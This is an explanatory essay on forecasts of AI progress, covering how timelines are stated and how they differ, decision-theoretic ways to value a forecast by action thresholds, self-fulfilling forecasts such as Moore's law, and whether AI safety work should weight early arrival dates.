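# What forecasts of AI progress are good for, and whether they should change what people do now

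## What AI forecasts claim, and what "optimistic" means

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about when artificial intelligence will first be able to do something. Forecasters survey researchers, run prediction markets, extend trends in computing power, or write scenarios. Forecasts are often about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose name for a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Some forecasters prefer *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. The published dates range from 2027 into the next century.

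Forecasters call their answer a *timeline*. A proper timeline spreads probability over the years in which one stated event might happen, but people often leave the event unstated. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary of November 2026, the blogger Zvi lists some of the events they may have in mind: the first system with a given capability, the first effect on the physical world, the moment when AI takes over its own research and development, or the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart, so two people who argue about "timelines" without naming the event may not disagree.

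### Dates and spreads

Suppose someone asks a forecaster, Ana, when an AI system will be able to keep a small firm's books for a whole year without human help. She gives it a 10% chance by the end of 2028, 30% by the end of 2031, 50% by the end of 2034 and 90% by the end of 2050. Her *median date* is 2034, the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Her *80% interval* runs from the 10% point to the 90% point, 2028 to 2050. The remaining 10% covers every later year and the possibility that it never happens.

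A second forecaster, Ben, has the same median date but an 80% interval of 2032 to 2037. A newspaper would report the same date for both. Suppose a bookkeeper wants to know whether her work is safe until the end of 2031. Ana puts the chance that it isn't at 30%, and Ben puts it below 10%, so the bookkeeper might well plan differently depending on which forecast she uses. Which of them to trust depends on their *calibration*, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If Ana is well calibrated, about three in ten of the events to which she gives a 30% chance will happen.

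Ana's spread is lopsided, with six years between her 10% point and her median, and sixteen between her median and her 90% point. Most AI timelines have this shape, because the event can't happen in the past but could happen any number of years from now. The most likely year is therefore usually earlier than the median, which has caused confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI, and many readers took its title as a prediction of the date. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

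The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, now publishes fuller forecasts. In its August 2026 update, forecaster Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to replace a leading AI company's programmers by January 2030, and an 80% chance by January 2035. His model had produced 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought those figures were too confident and lowered them. His forecast leaves a 20% chance that AI reaches this point after January 2035 or never.

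### Two kinds of optimism

Writers on AI use "optimistic" in two senses, often without noticing. It can mean that a predicted date is early, as with a builder's delivery date, or that a person expects things to go well, as with a patient. Someone can be optimistic in one sense but not the other, for example by predicting that AI will advance quickly and cause harm.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, is among the most optimistic forecasters in the first sense, because he expects very fast progress, but he dreads it. His group's newest forecast puts runaway AI progress in 2027, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as "scared, sad, and angry" about it. The Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* that he put the chance of the present course ending in catastrophe, including human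 extinction, at about 70%.

The opposite combination, a late date for AGI and hope about AI's effects, is more common than the public argument suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and of *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting political and other events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expects AGI in 2047, yet 69.8% of superforecasters expect AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. If the same people answered both questions, at least about a fifth of them must hold both views, since half gave 2047 or later and only about 30% were not hopeful. Because the twenty years end before 2047, these superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect before AGI arrives.

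Calling both Kokotajlo and the hopeful superforecasters "optimists" would hide how they differ. From here on, an *early forecast* puts powerful AI sooner than most forecasters expect, and a *late forecast* puts it later. Neither term implies anything about whether the result will be good. Both are relative to what most forecasters expect, which has changed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, points out that one large survey of AI researchers put machines that outperform humans at every task in 2047, thirteen years sooner than a survey taken a year before. An answer of 2047 would have counted as early in the previous survey.

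### How far current forecasts differ

The earliest of the prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project. Its basic milestone is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo put his median for this at mid-2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland put his at mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. Lifland's own median for it had been about 2030. A system that can replace a company's researchers can presumably replace its programmers too, so the April medians for the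 automated coder now look late given the group's newer forecast.

The biggest reason for the jump was a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and estimated that it was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the model of the forecaster with the earliest dates had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by that month. This is a good reason to revise the model, but a weaker one for outsiders to adopt the new dates, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones reports, and the forecasters say they published in haste and may have made modelling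 errors. Zvi thinks the revision goes in the right direction but still puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter predictions, fall in the middle. In late July 2026, its list of AGI questions gave October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Each question defines its system by a set of tests. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, finds the definition of AGI too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind, and too lax because it omits pursuing long projects and having new scientific ideas. The forecasters also seem to be people with an unusual interest in AI.

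| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder, as defined above | Medians: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Unclear in April; from August, progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
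| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes an easier set of tests, without robotics | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: one system passes a harder set of tests, including robotics | October 2032 | None |
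| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI: most of the panel agrees that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Medians: 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100, to which both groups give 80% |

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050, in the last row, is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone whose own answers matched the panel's medians would put the chance of that at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI would reach 50% when the conditional chance reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional figures are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them puts that point at about 2057. The same person would give AGI by 2039 an overall chance of 20%.

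The dates in the rows differ partly because the forecasts use different definitions. The survey of AI researchers that gave 2047 for machines better than humans at every task gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation requires employers to put the machines to work, and that requirement, along with any other effects of changing the question, added 69 years. Sarma and colleagues add that the framing of the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

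The AI Futures Project's medians are twenty years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's, even though its target is harder in terms of capability. Its top-expert-dominating AI must surpass the best humans at virtually everything, with roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the Institute's AGI need only beat a very good professional at nine tasks in ten. The Institute does have other requirements, on price, commercial availability and agreement among the panel, and its panelists could allow for governments slowing things down. They also answered half a year before METR's report. These differences might explain several years of the gap, but hardly most of it.

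A narrower question from the same survey supports that reading, because everyone was given the same definition. The Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Sarma and colleagues observe that even specialists who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. The philosopher Toby Ord argues from such disagreement that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

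The remaining disagreement is factual, and part of it is about which evidence to extrapolate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that influential early forecasts rely on benchmarks, whose tasks are tidy enough for a computer to mark. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. The AI Futures Project has begun to supplement benchmarks with estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers and with AI companies' revenue. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

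### Lead time, and who has to decide

Most of the dates in dispute are two to ten years away, or would be if the forecasters who expect earlier dates were right. This is awkward because many of the things people might do about AI have a *lead time*, the time between starting an action and its taking effect, in the same range. A degree takes three or four years, and a doctorate takes longer. A major law can take several years from first draft to enforcement, and a large power plant can take from a few years to well over ten. A new research field may need a decade, because it has to train its first teachers before they can train anyone else.

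If a powerful system were due in six months, none of these could be ready for it, and people would have to work with what they already had. If it were due in forty years, they could wait and watch. For dates in between, they have to commit before the evidence arrives. Suppose a student who believes Ana is thinking of a four-year accountancy degree. If she starts in autumn 2027, she graduates in 2031, and Ana gives a 30% chance that AI can do a bookkeeper's job by the end of that year. She could wait two years to see how things develop, but then she would graduate in 2033, when the chance is higher still, and she would have lost two years of the career she was deciding about.

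Governments face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Advice to governments also takes time to produce. Sarma and colleagues note that the first edition of the safety report, published in January 2025, needed two updates that year because AI capabilities were advancing too fast for its annual cycle. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. If they are right, it may arrive before institutions can complete much of the preparation that the RAND review recommends.

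People use these forecasts to make different decisions. An individual may have to decide whether to start a long course of training. A company must decide whether to keep hiring juniors whose work AI may take over before they become seniors. A government must decide whether to write rules now for systems that nobody has built. A charitable funder can pay people who are already able to do useful work, or fund a research field that will mature in the 2030s. The funder's choice depends heavily on *leverage*, which is how much a given effort achieves if AI arrives at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. An investor must decide what to pay today for shares whose value depends on demand for AI chips years from now.

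Some choices, called *robust actions*, are easier because they make sense whether AI comes early or late. For other choices, each user has an *action threshold*, the probability above which preparing is better, on average, than not preparing. Thresholds differ because the downsides of preparing and of being unprepared vary between users. A 20% chance of AGI by 2039 could be enough reason for a defence ministry to draw up plans but not for a dentist to retrain. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about a government official and a venture capitalist, who may accept the same forecast but act differently because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

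## Whether a forecast is useful only if it prompts action

On a strict view, a forecast is useful only if somebody makes a better decision because of it, however accurate it is. The same forecast can then be useful to a defence ministry and useless to a dentist, even if both believe it. This view comes from meteorology and the mathematics of business decisions, and is older than the argument about AI. The strict view is mostly right, but the popular version of it, that a forecast must prompt somebody to act, is wrong even in simple cases.

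### Accuracy and value

The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *What is a good forecast?* (1993), distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. *Consistency* is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. *Quality* is the match between the forecast and what happens. *Value* is the benefit people get from using the forecast to make decisions. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), a newsletter article from Europe's main weather-forecasting centre, begins with Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value".

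Forecasters control only the consistency of their forecasts, and outsiders can seldom check it. Brooks and Doswell (1996) had to leave consistency out when they evaluated a set of weather forecasts. The quality of a forecast of tomorrow's rain is easy to check, but nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI because it has not arrived. People who use these AGI forecasts have to judge their value without knowing their quality.

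Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, had already shown how to calculate such value in *Information Value Theory* (1966). His example was a company that bids for a building contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' bids. The most it should pay a clairvoyant to reveal one of these is its average profit if it hears the clairvoyant before choosing its bid, minus its average profit if it doesn't. This difference is the *value of information*.

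Suppose the company's costs could be anything up to £1 million and the lowest rival bid anything up to £2 million, with every figure equally likely. The company's best bid is £1.25 million, which brings an average profit of about £281,000. Knowing the lowest rival bid would double that average, because the company could bid just below it, or stay out if it was too low to be worth beating. Knowing its own costs in advance would add only about £10,000, because the company would adjust its bid a little and win slightly more profitable work. The company is very unsure about both figures, but learning the rival bid would change what it does much more than learning its costs.

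### The action threshold

Suppose a regional council can set up a retraining scheme for bookkeepers for £10 million. If AI that can keep a small firm's books for a year without help arrives before the middle of 2030, and there is no scheme, the region will lose £100 million in wages and benefit payments. The scheme would prevent the whole loss. If the AI arrives later, it causes no loss with or without the scheme, but the council can't recover its £10 million. The council believes Ana, the forecaster who gave the AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 30% chance by the end of 2031. The middle of 2030 is halfway between those dates, so her forecast implies a chance of about 20% by then.

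Call the cost of preparing C, the loss it avoids L, and the chance of early arrival p. Preparing costs C whatever happens. Not preparing costs L if AI arrives early and nothing otherwise, which averages out at p × L. The council should prepare if C is less than p × L, or in other words if

p > C/L.

The action threshold is therefore C/L, which here is 10/100, or 10%. Ana's 20% is above it, so the council should spend £10 million to prepare, because doing nothing would cost £20 million on average. Palmer and Richardson use the same rule for a governor deciding whether to evacuate a city before a hurricane.

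The council is preparing for something that will probably not happen. If it had believed Ben, who puts the chance before 2032 below 10%, it would have been right to do nothing. If Ana had given it only her best guess, "not before 2030", it might also have done nothing, which would have doubled its average cost.

Palmer and Richardson found a similar effect in real weather forecasts. They compared their centre's most detailed single forecast with its *ensemble*, a set of many forecasts that gives users a probability, for predicting days with more than five millimetres of rain in the European summer of 2014. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio of cost to loss. Users whose ratio was very high or very low would have done better to rely on how often it normally rains than on the single forecast.

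The rule depends heavily on L. If the scheme would prevent only half the loss, L would be £50 million, the threshold would be 20%, and the council would have no reason to prefer either choice. The rule is also based on averages. A council that would go bankrupt if it lost £100 million might reasonably prepare even at a chance well below 10%.

### What different forecasts are worth

Suppose the council can hire another forecaster, Carla, who studies AI more closely than Ana does. When a technology like this is going to arrive early, Carla warns of it 80% of the time (her hits). When it isn't, she still warns of it 20% of the time (her false alarms). Imagine a hundred councils in the same position. AI arrives early for twenty of them, and Carla warns sixteen of those. It arrives later for the other eighty, and she warns sixteen of those too. Half of the thirty-two councils she warns will see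 an early arrival, so all thirty-two should prepare. Of the sixty-eight she doesn't warn, four will see one. That is about 6%, which is below the threshold, so none of the sixty-eight should prepare.

Thirty-two councils pay £10 million each and four lose £100 million each, a total of £720 million. The average cost is £7.2 million, compared with £10 million without Carla, so her advice is worth £2.8 million to each council.

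Dev is less reliable, with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%. He warns forty-four of the hundred councils, and twelve of them (27%) will see an early arrival. Eight of the fifty-six he doesn't warn (14%) will see one too. His advice contains information, because a council should be less worried if he doesn't warn it. But 14% is still above the threshold, so the council should prepare whatever Dev says, and it has no reason to pay him. If the councils followed his advice, their average cost would rise to £12.4 million, which is more than it would be with no forecaster.

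| Adviser | Chance of early arrival after a warning | Chance after no warning | Best plan | Average cost | Worth of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | Prepare | £10m | – |
| Dev (60% hits, 40% false alarms) | 27% | 14% | Prepare whatever he says | £10m | £0 |
| Carla (80% hits, 20% false alarms) | 50% | 6% | Prepare only if she warns | £7.2m | £2.8m |
| Someone with perfect foresight | 100% | 0% | Prepare only after a warning | £2m | £8m |

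No forecaster could be worth more than £8 million to this council, because even with perfect foresight the council would have to pay for the scheme in the 20% of cases where AI arrives early. Palmer and Richardson score forecasts from 0, for relying on the normal frequency of an event, to 1, for perfect foresight. Carla scores 0.35 on that scale.

Dev's forecast could still be useful to someone else. If a neighbouring council's scheme costs £20 million, its threshold for preparing is 20%, which is between the 14% and 27% that Dev's two possible answers imply. The council should prepare only if Dev warns it, and his advice is worth £3.2 million. A forecast is valuable to a user only if its possible answers fall on both sides of that user's threshold, so there is no single answer to whether AI forecasts are useful in general.

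This also explains why better forecasts are not always more valuable. If Dev's hit rate rose and his false alarm rate fell by the same amount, his advice would remain worthless to the first council until his hit rate reached about 69%. After that, each further percentage point would be worth £260,000. Murphy described such uneven relationships and pointed out that value can even fall as quality rises if the measure of quality is too simple. For example, a forecaster who catches half of the early arrivals and has 5% false alarms would be right for 86 councils in 100, compared with Carla's 80. But that forecaster's advice would be worth nothing, because the chance of early arrival after no warning would still be nearly 12%.

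Real users may get less than these sums imply. *What is the true value of forecasts?* points out that standard models assume users who are good at statistics and know exactly how reliable the forecasts are, so Carla's £2.8 million is what a council like that would gain. Doswell and Brooks conclude in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* that theory can contribute little to measuring what forecasts are worth in practice, and that forecasters need to work closely with users to find out.

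### Stopping, confirming and coming too late

Without Carla, the council would have set up the scheme. All of her value comes from the cases where she gives no warning and the council saves its money. Among the hundred councils, sixty-eight save £10 million each and four of those lose £100 million each, for a net gain of £280 million. A forecast like this is useful even though nobody does anything about it, contrary to a common complaint. Similarly, a student who reads a forecast that advanced AI will arrive late, and stays on her accountancy course, may have made a better decision because of it.

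If Carla does warn the council, it goes ahead with the scheme it was already planning. Her fee is still not wasted, just as a house survey is not wasted when the surveyor finds no damp. The council didn't know in advance what she would say, and the £2.8 million is an average over both of her possible answers. Dev's advice was not worth seeking, because neither of his answers could have changed the plan.

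Forecasts can also come too late. If the retraining scheme needs two years' lead time, the council has to start by the middle of 2028, and even a perfect forecast in the summer of 2029 would be no use for this. *Predictability past predictability present* makes the same point about weather forecasts, whose value depends on people's ability to reduce the damage as well as on the information provided. Sarma and colleagues apply it to jobs, arguing that governments can wait for visible effects on employment before they pay for much retraining, but need years of legislation and administration to set up the capacity to retrain people and benefits that workers can carry between employers.

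More often, a user gets a rough forecast early and better ones later. Millner and Heyen (2017) give the example of a relief organisation that receives a forecast on Sunday for a hurricane's position on Friday. Its director knows that more accurate forecasts will follow and that moving supplies a second time will be expensive. She has to consider both to work out what Sunday's forecast is worth.

The council's sums change in the same way if everyone will know by the summer of 2029 whether AI is about to arrive, and the council could then rush a scheme through for £30 million. In that case it should wait even without Carla's advice, because it has only a 20% chance of needing the rushed scheme, an average cost of £6 million. If it hires Carla, it should prepare now if she warns it and otherwise wait, which costs £4.4 million on average. Her advice is therefore worth £1.6 million instead of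 £2.8 million. A later forecast makes today's less valuable if people can still act on the later one. This matters for AI because some forecasters revise their dates several times a year. But a new research field that takes ten years to build may be impossible to rush at any price.

### Forecasts that nobody acts on

Many AI forecasts, such as predictions of next year's scores on mathematics or programming tests, are not about anything a council, a company or a student has to decide. Defenders of these forecasts say they are useful in other ways.

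Forecasts that nobody acts on can still help people learn whom to trust. Suppose the council finds a new forecaster and thinks she is equally likely to be as good as Carla or as bad as Dev. If it follows her advice, its average cost is £9.8 million, halfway between £7.2 million with Carla's advice and £12.4 million with Dev's, so her advice is barely worth having. If the council knew which she was, it could follow good advice and ignore bad advice, and its average cost would be £8.6 million. A track record that showed which she was would therefore be worth £1.2 million to the council, even if nobody had ever used the predictions in it. However, Sarma and colleagues caution that forecasters who are well calibrated on precise, short-term questions may be poorly calibrated on vague, long-term ones, such as "when will AGI arrive?"

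Forecasts can also test a theory of how AI develops. The AI Futures Project had made numerical forecasts, so it could see from METR's report on Anthropic that something in its forecasting model was probably wrong. Not everyone thinks predictions teach much this way. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast for the online magazine Reboot, Jessica Dai spoke with Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic. Huang said she would rather have a good explanation of how things work than an accurate date. She mentioned a Metaculus question about when machines will reach parity with humans, which counts as settled once an AI matches three graduate students in exams on physics, mathematics and computer science. Dai pointed out that an AI could meet this standard because students got worse.

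Huang's example shows that a correct forecast may support the wrong theory, but it is also a reason to ask better questions. The harder problem is that almost any knowledge might improve some decision one day. If such remote benefits count, the strict view no longer rules anything out. It seems fair to ask people who claim this kind of value for a forecast which belief they would give up if the forecast failed.

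The last use of forecasts is to give many people the same expectation. A power company won't build a line to a data centre that may never open, and the data centre's owner won't build until the line is certain. If a forecast leads both to expect that the line will be needed in 2029, and each knows that the other expects this, both can start work. The forecast helps them even if it is no more accurate than their own guesses, because they share it. This use fits the view that a forecast is useful only if it prompts action, since both act on it, but their actions also partly determine whether the forecast is accurate.

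### How Moore's law became a plan

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had doubled about every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. The forecast, now called *Moore's law*, was an extrapolation from a few data points, and no law of physics required it to hold.

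Making a new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software, all ready at about the same time. Their suppliers have to begin years ahead, so they need to know what chip makers will want. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, published a technology roadmap in 1994 that took Moore's law as its baseline. Companies, investors and governments could plan their research and spending around it. Companies that expected their rivals to keep pace with Moore's law were also under pressure to do the same. By 1996 Moore was calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

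Besides belief, this required an industry able to keep up the pace and customers who wanted the faster chips. No roadmap would have helped if the laws of physics had set a much lower limit. Moore's prediction probably had more influence on whether many companies improved chips in step than on whether chips improved at all.

Forecasters of AI may influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues expect forecasts of early advances to attract money and talented people, and forecasts of late ones to discourage investment or make people complacent. Huang compares this to venture capital, in which excitement about a product brings in so much money that the product wins its market. Neither measures the size of the effect.

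Even a modest effect on investment can make a forecast inaccurate once it is published. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 15% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every ten percentage points in a published forecast attract enough investment to add 2.5 points to that chance. A forecaster who announces 15% raises the true chance to 18.75%, so the forecast is too low, whereas announcing 20% raises the chance to exactly 20%. If investors responded more strongly, and mostly once the forecast passed some level, two quite different forecasts could each be accurate if published, and the forecaster would in effect be choosing between them.

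Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are less useful than Moore's law for coordinating suppliers, because they are so vague. A supplier could tell from the chip industry's roadmap what equipment to have ready in a given year, but a date for AGI doesn't tell suppliers what to make. Forecasts of how many chips and how much electricity AI companies will need seem more likely to be self-fulfilling, since other companies can build enough to meet them. That might bring AGI sooner if a lack of computing power is holding it back, but not if a new idea is needed.

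A forecast can also prompt people to act in ways that make it wrong. Dai mentions a suspicion that Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 American presidential election partly because forecasters were so confident she would win that some of her supporters stayed at home, though Dai admits that this is hard to establish afterwards. People who publish alarming AI forecasts usually hope for this kind of reaction. If a government read *AI 2027* and slowed AI development in alarm, the scenario would turn out to be inaccurate because it had been useful. In Murphy's terms, the forecast's quality would fall as its value rose.

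Action prompted by a forecast can make the forecast wrong. Forecasters can partly avoid this by stating a condition, as Lifland and colleagues did when they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. A government that slows AI development in response doesn't prove such a forecast wrong, but if there is a slowdown, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right.

### Showing readers what they can change

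Huang's main complaint about *AI 2027* was that readers could do so little with it. In a post soon after its publication, she called the attempt to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the confident narrative made one future look inevitable, although its authors said they hoped to avoid that future. She would have preferred them to explain what drives AI progress and where people could change its direction. The story's ending depends on whether a small oversight committee votes to slow down, a decision in which almost no reader would have a part. Dai suggested showing many possible paths and the choices that lead to each. A friend of Huang's who works on AI safety had found the scenario depressing, which is concerning but is weak evidence about readers in general.

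Kokotajlo replied to Huang's post. By her account, he said his group didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. He said policy proposals would follow, and would make more sense to people who knew where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a few powerful people in private. Huang thought he probably underrated his influence, and asked why the group hadn't waited to publish the scenario and the proposals together.

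Whether her objection is right depends on who is reading. The council in the example can't affect when AI arrives, so the chance of early arrival is all it needs to know about timing, just as the chance of rain is all someone needs to know about the weather when deciding whether to take an umbrella. A government that might delay AI also needs to know how much its action would change that chance. Suppose a restriction on AI development would cost £10 million and early arrival would cost £100 million. The restriction is worth having only if it lowers the chance of early arrival by more than ten percentage points. A forecast of 20% doesn't settle this, since the restriction might reduce the chance to 5% or only to 19%.

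The government needs a pair of forecasts, one for what happens if it acts and one for what happens if it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues recommend this, and suggest asking how AI timelines would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic strategies. Such forecasts are harder to check because only one of each pair can be tested. Huang and Dai are right that most published AI forecasts leave out what people with power over AI most need to know. For people who can prepare for AI progress but not influence it, a plain probability may be enough, and a detailed account of other people's choices could be a distraction.

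### Why organisations rarely use forecasts

Forecasters have known for decades how to produce well-calibrated probabilities on many political and economic questions, yet few companies and governments use them routinely. Sarma and colleagues attribute this partly to forecasts not comparing what would happen if people acted with what would happen if they didn't. Senior officials mostly want to know what they should do, and a forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance hasn't answered that question.

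Even organisations that only need to prepare often find that the forecast is about the wrong thing. The council wants to know how many local bookkeepers will lose their jobs, how quickly, and how many could retrain. Forecasters on a public website are more likely to predict when an AI will pass a certain test, and usually nobody has the job of working out what that implies for the region. The council may also never have estimated its own C and L, in which case it has no threshold to compare with the 20% forecast.

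Officials may also worry about their reputations. If a council records probabilities, its leaders can be shown to have been wrong, including those who were promoted for their judgement. A forecaster's good average over several hundred questions also reassures an official less than it should when that official has one big decision to make and will be blamed if it goes badly. If an official sets up the scheme and AI arrives late, everyone can see that the £10 million achieved nothing, even if the decision was sound.

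Some of these obstacles have little to do with accuracy. In *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, a RAND study of how businesses use weather forecasts, Nelson and Winter (1960) concluded that forecasters could make their work more valuable by presenting it in a better form, even if their skill did not improve. For AI, this might mean giving the chance that a capability arrives by the date a particular user has to commit to a decision, instead of a median arrival date. Organisations' neglect of forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts are bad. It is stronger evidence that better accuracy alone would not get them used, which is one reason some people think forecasting deserves less money.

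An organisation is more likely to use a forecast if it decides beforehand how it will respond. The council could resolve now to fund the scheme if the chance of early arrival is above 10% at the 2028 deadline. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing concrete signs that would make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. They advise against making the response automatic, because the meaning of a milestone is hard to settle in advance. They also observe that AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, but no single achievement has changed policy dramatically. If the council intends to act on its 10% threshold, it would help to set aside the £10 million when it chooses that number.

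## The case for acting mainly on early dates

The council in the retraining example could prepare for AI but not influence it. Other people try to influence how AI turns out. Some work in *AI safety*, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and others on the laws and institutions that might govern it. A year of their work may achieve more if AI comes soon than if it comes late. If so, they should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify.

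To find that weight, they multiply each case's probability by its leverage, which is how much a year's work achieves in that case. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving early and a 75% chance of arriving late, and a year's work achieves three times as much in the early case. The early case gets a weight of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the late case gets 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The weights are equal, so someone who thinks early arrival has only a 25% chance should still give it half her attention.

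Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, is a leading defender of this view. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, quantified Greenblatt's arguments in *Timelines to what?* (2026). Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, lists considerations on both sides and favours early dates, though less firmly.

### Why early work may achieve more

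One of Greenblatt's arguments, as Levin condenses them, is about *neglectedness*, or how few people are working on a problem. If AI comes late, many more people, including world leaders, will probably have turned their attention to it by then, and today's projects will have had time to produce results, so one more person will make less difference. Delaney adds that the world is not taking the possibility of a sudden near-term leap in AI very seriously, which gives unusual influence to the few people who do.

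Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, puts the past growth of the effective altruism movement, from which AI safety draws many of its people, at 10–25% a year. If AI safety grows at the same rate, and each newcomer's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field, someone working now would achieve roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much as someone working five years later. The ratio would be larger if governments suddenly took up the problem, and smaller if newcomers kept finding useful work that nobody else was doing.

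However, early dates are neglected only if few people are already acting on them. Toby Ord, who favours planning for a wide range of dates, accepts in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that the work is more neglected now, but he suspects that professionals in the field already lean heavily towards early arrival. Levin isn't sure that the field's current division of effort is far from what his own numbers imply. Even if he is right about how the field should divide its effort, the next recruit may have no reason to focus on early arrival.

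Greenblatt also argues that preparing for early dates is more *tractable*, meaning it is easier to make progress. If powerful AI arrives within two or three years, people can be fairly confident about which companies and countries will build it, roughly what techniques they will use, and which politicians will be in office. They can write a safety plan for a particular company or test a safeguard on a system much like the one that will need it. Work aimed at the 2040s has to allow for companies that don't exist yet and techniques nobody has thought of. Levin suggests that people may also find it easier to work on a danger that is close and concrete.

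But knowing who will be in charge doesn't mean being able to persuade them. Delaney points out that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules have a reason to plan for later dates, when someone else will be president. Tractability is therefore a better reason to focus on early dates for engineers already working at AI companies than for people whose plans need a new law.

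The danger may also be greater if AI comes early, because people will have had less time to find safeguards and governments less time to prepare. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the safety community had focused too much on "overly optimistic worlds", and that it was reasonable to concentrate on desperate ones because much of the risk lay there. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving early, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40% if it does and 4% if it arrives late. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 13%, and early arrival accounts for 10 of those 13 percentage points. Someone who wants only to prevent a catastrophe would spend most of her effort preparing for early arrival, even though she thinks it probably won't happen.

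The case for acting mainly on early dates depends on late arrival being fairly safe. If catastrophe instead follows 95% of early arrivals and 70% of late ones, most of the risk comes from late arrival. That risk may also be easier to reduce, because effort tends to make the most difference when the odds are close to even. Delaney calls focusing on such cases "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for playing as though the card that would save you is still to come. So a pessimist about AI may have less reason to concentrate on early dates than someone who expects it to go fairly well.

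### Delaney's verdict

Delaney gives several other reasons to plan for late dates. Many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence in ten years. Adding people can't speed up some projects, because each step has to wait for the one before. International agreements may be like this, and so are social movements, which grow slowly at first. A late arrival might also give society time to manage AI wisely and end up with a much better future, although it would also give autocracies, notably China, more time to take the lead.

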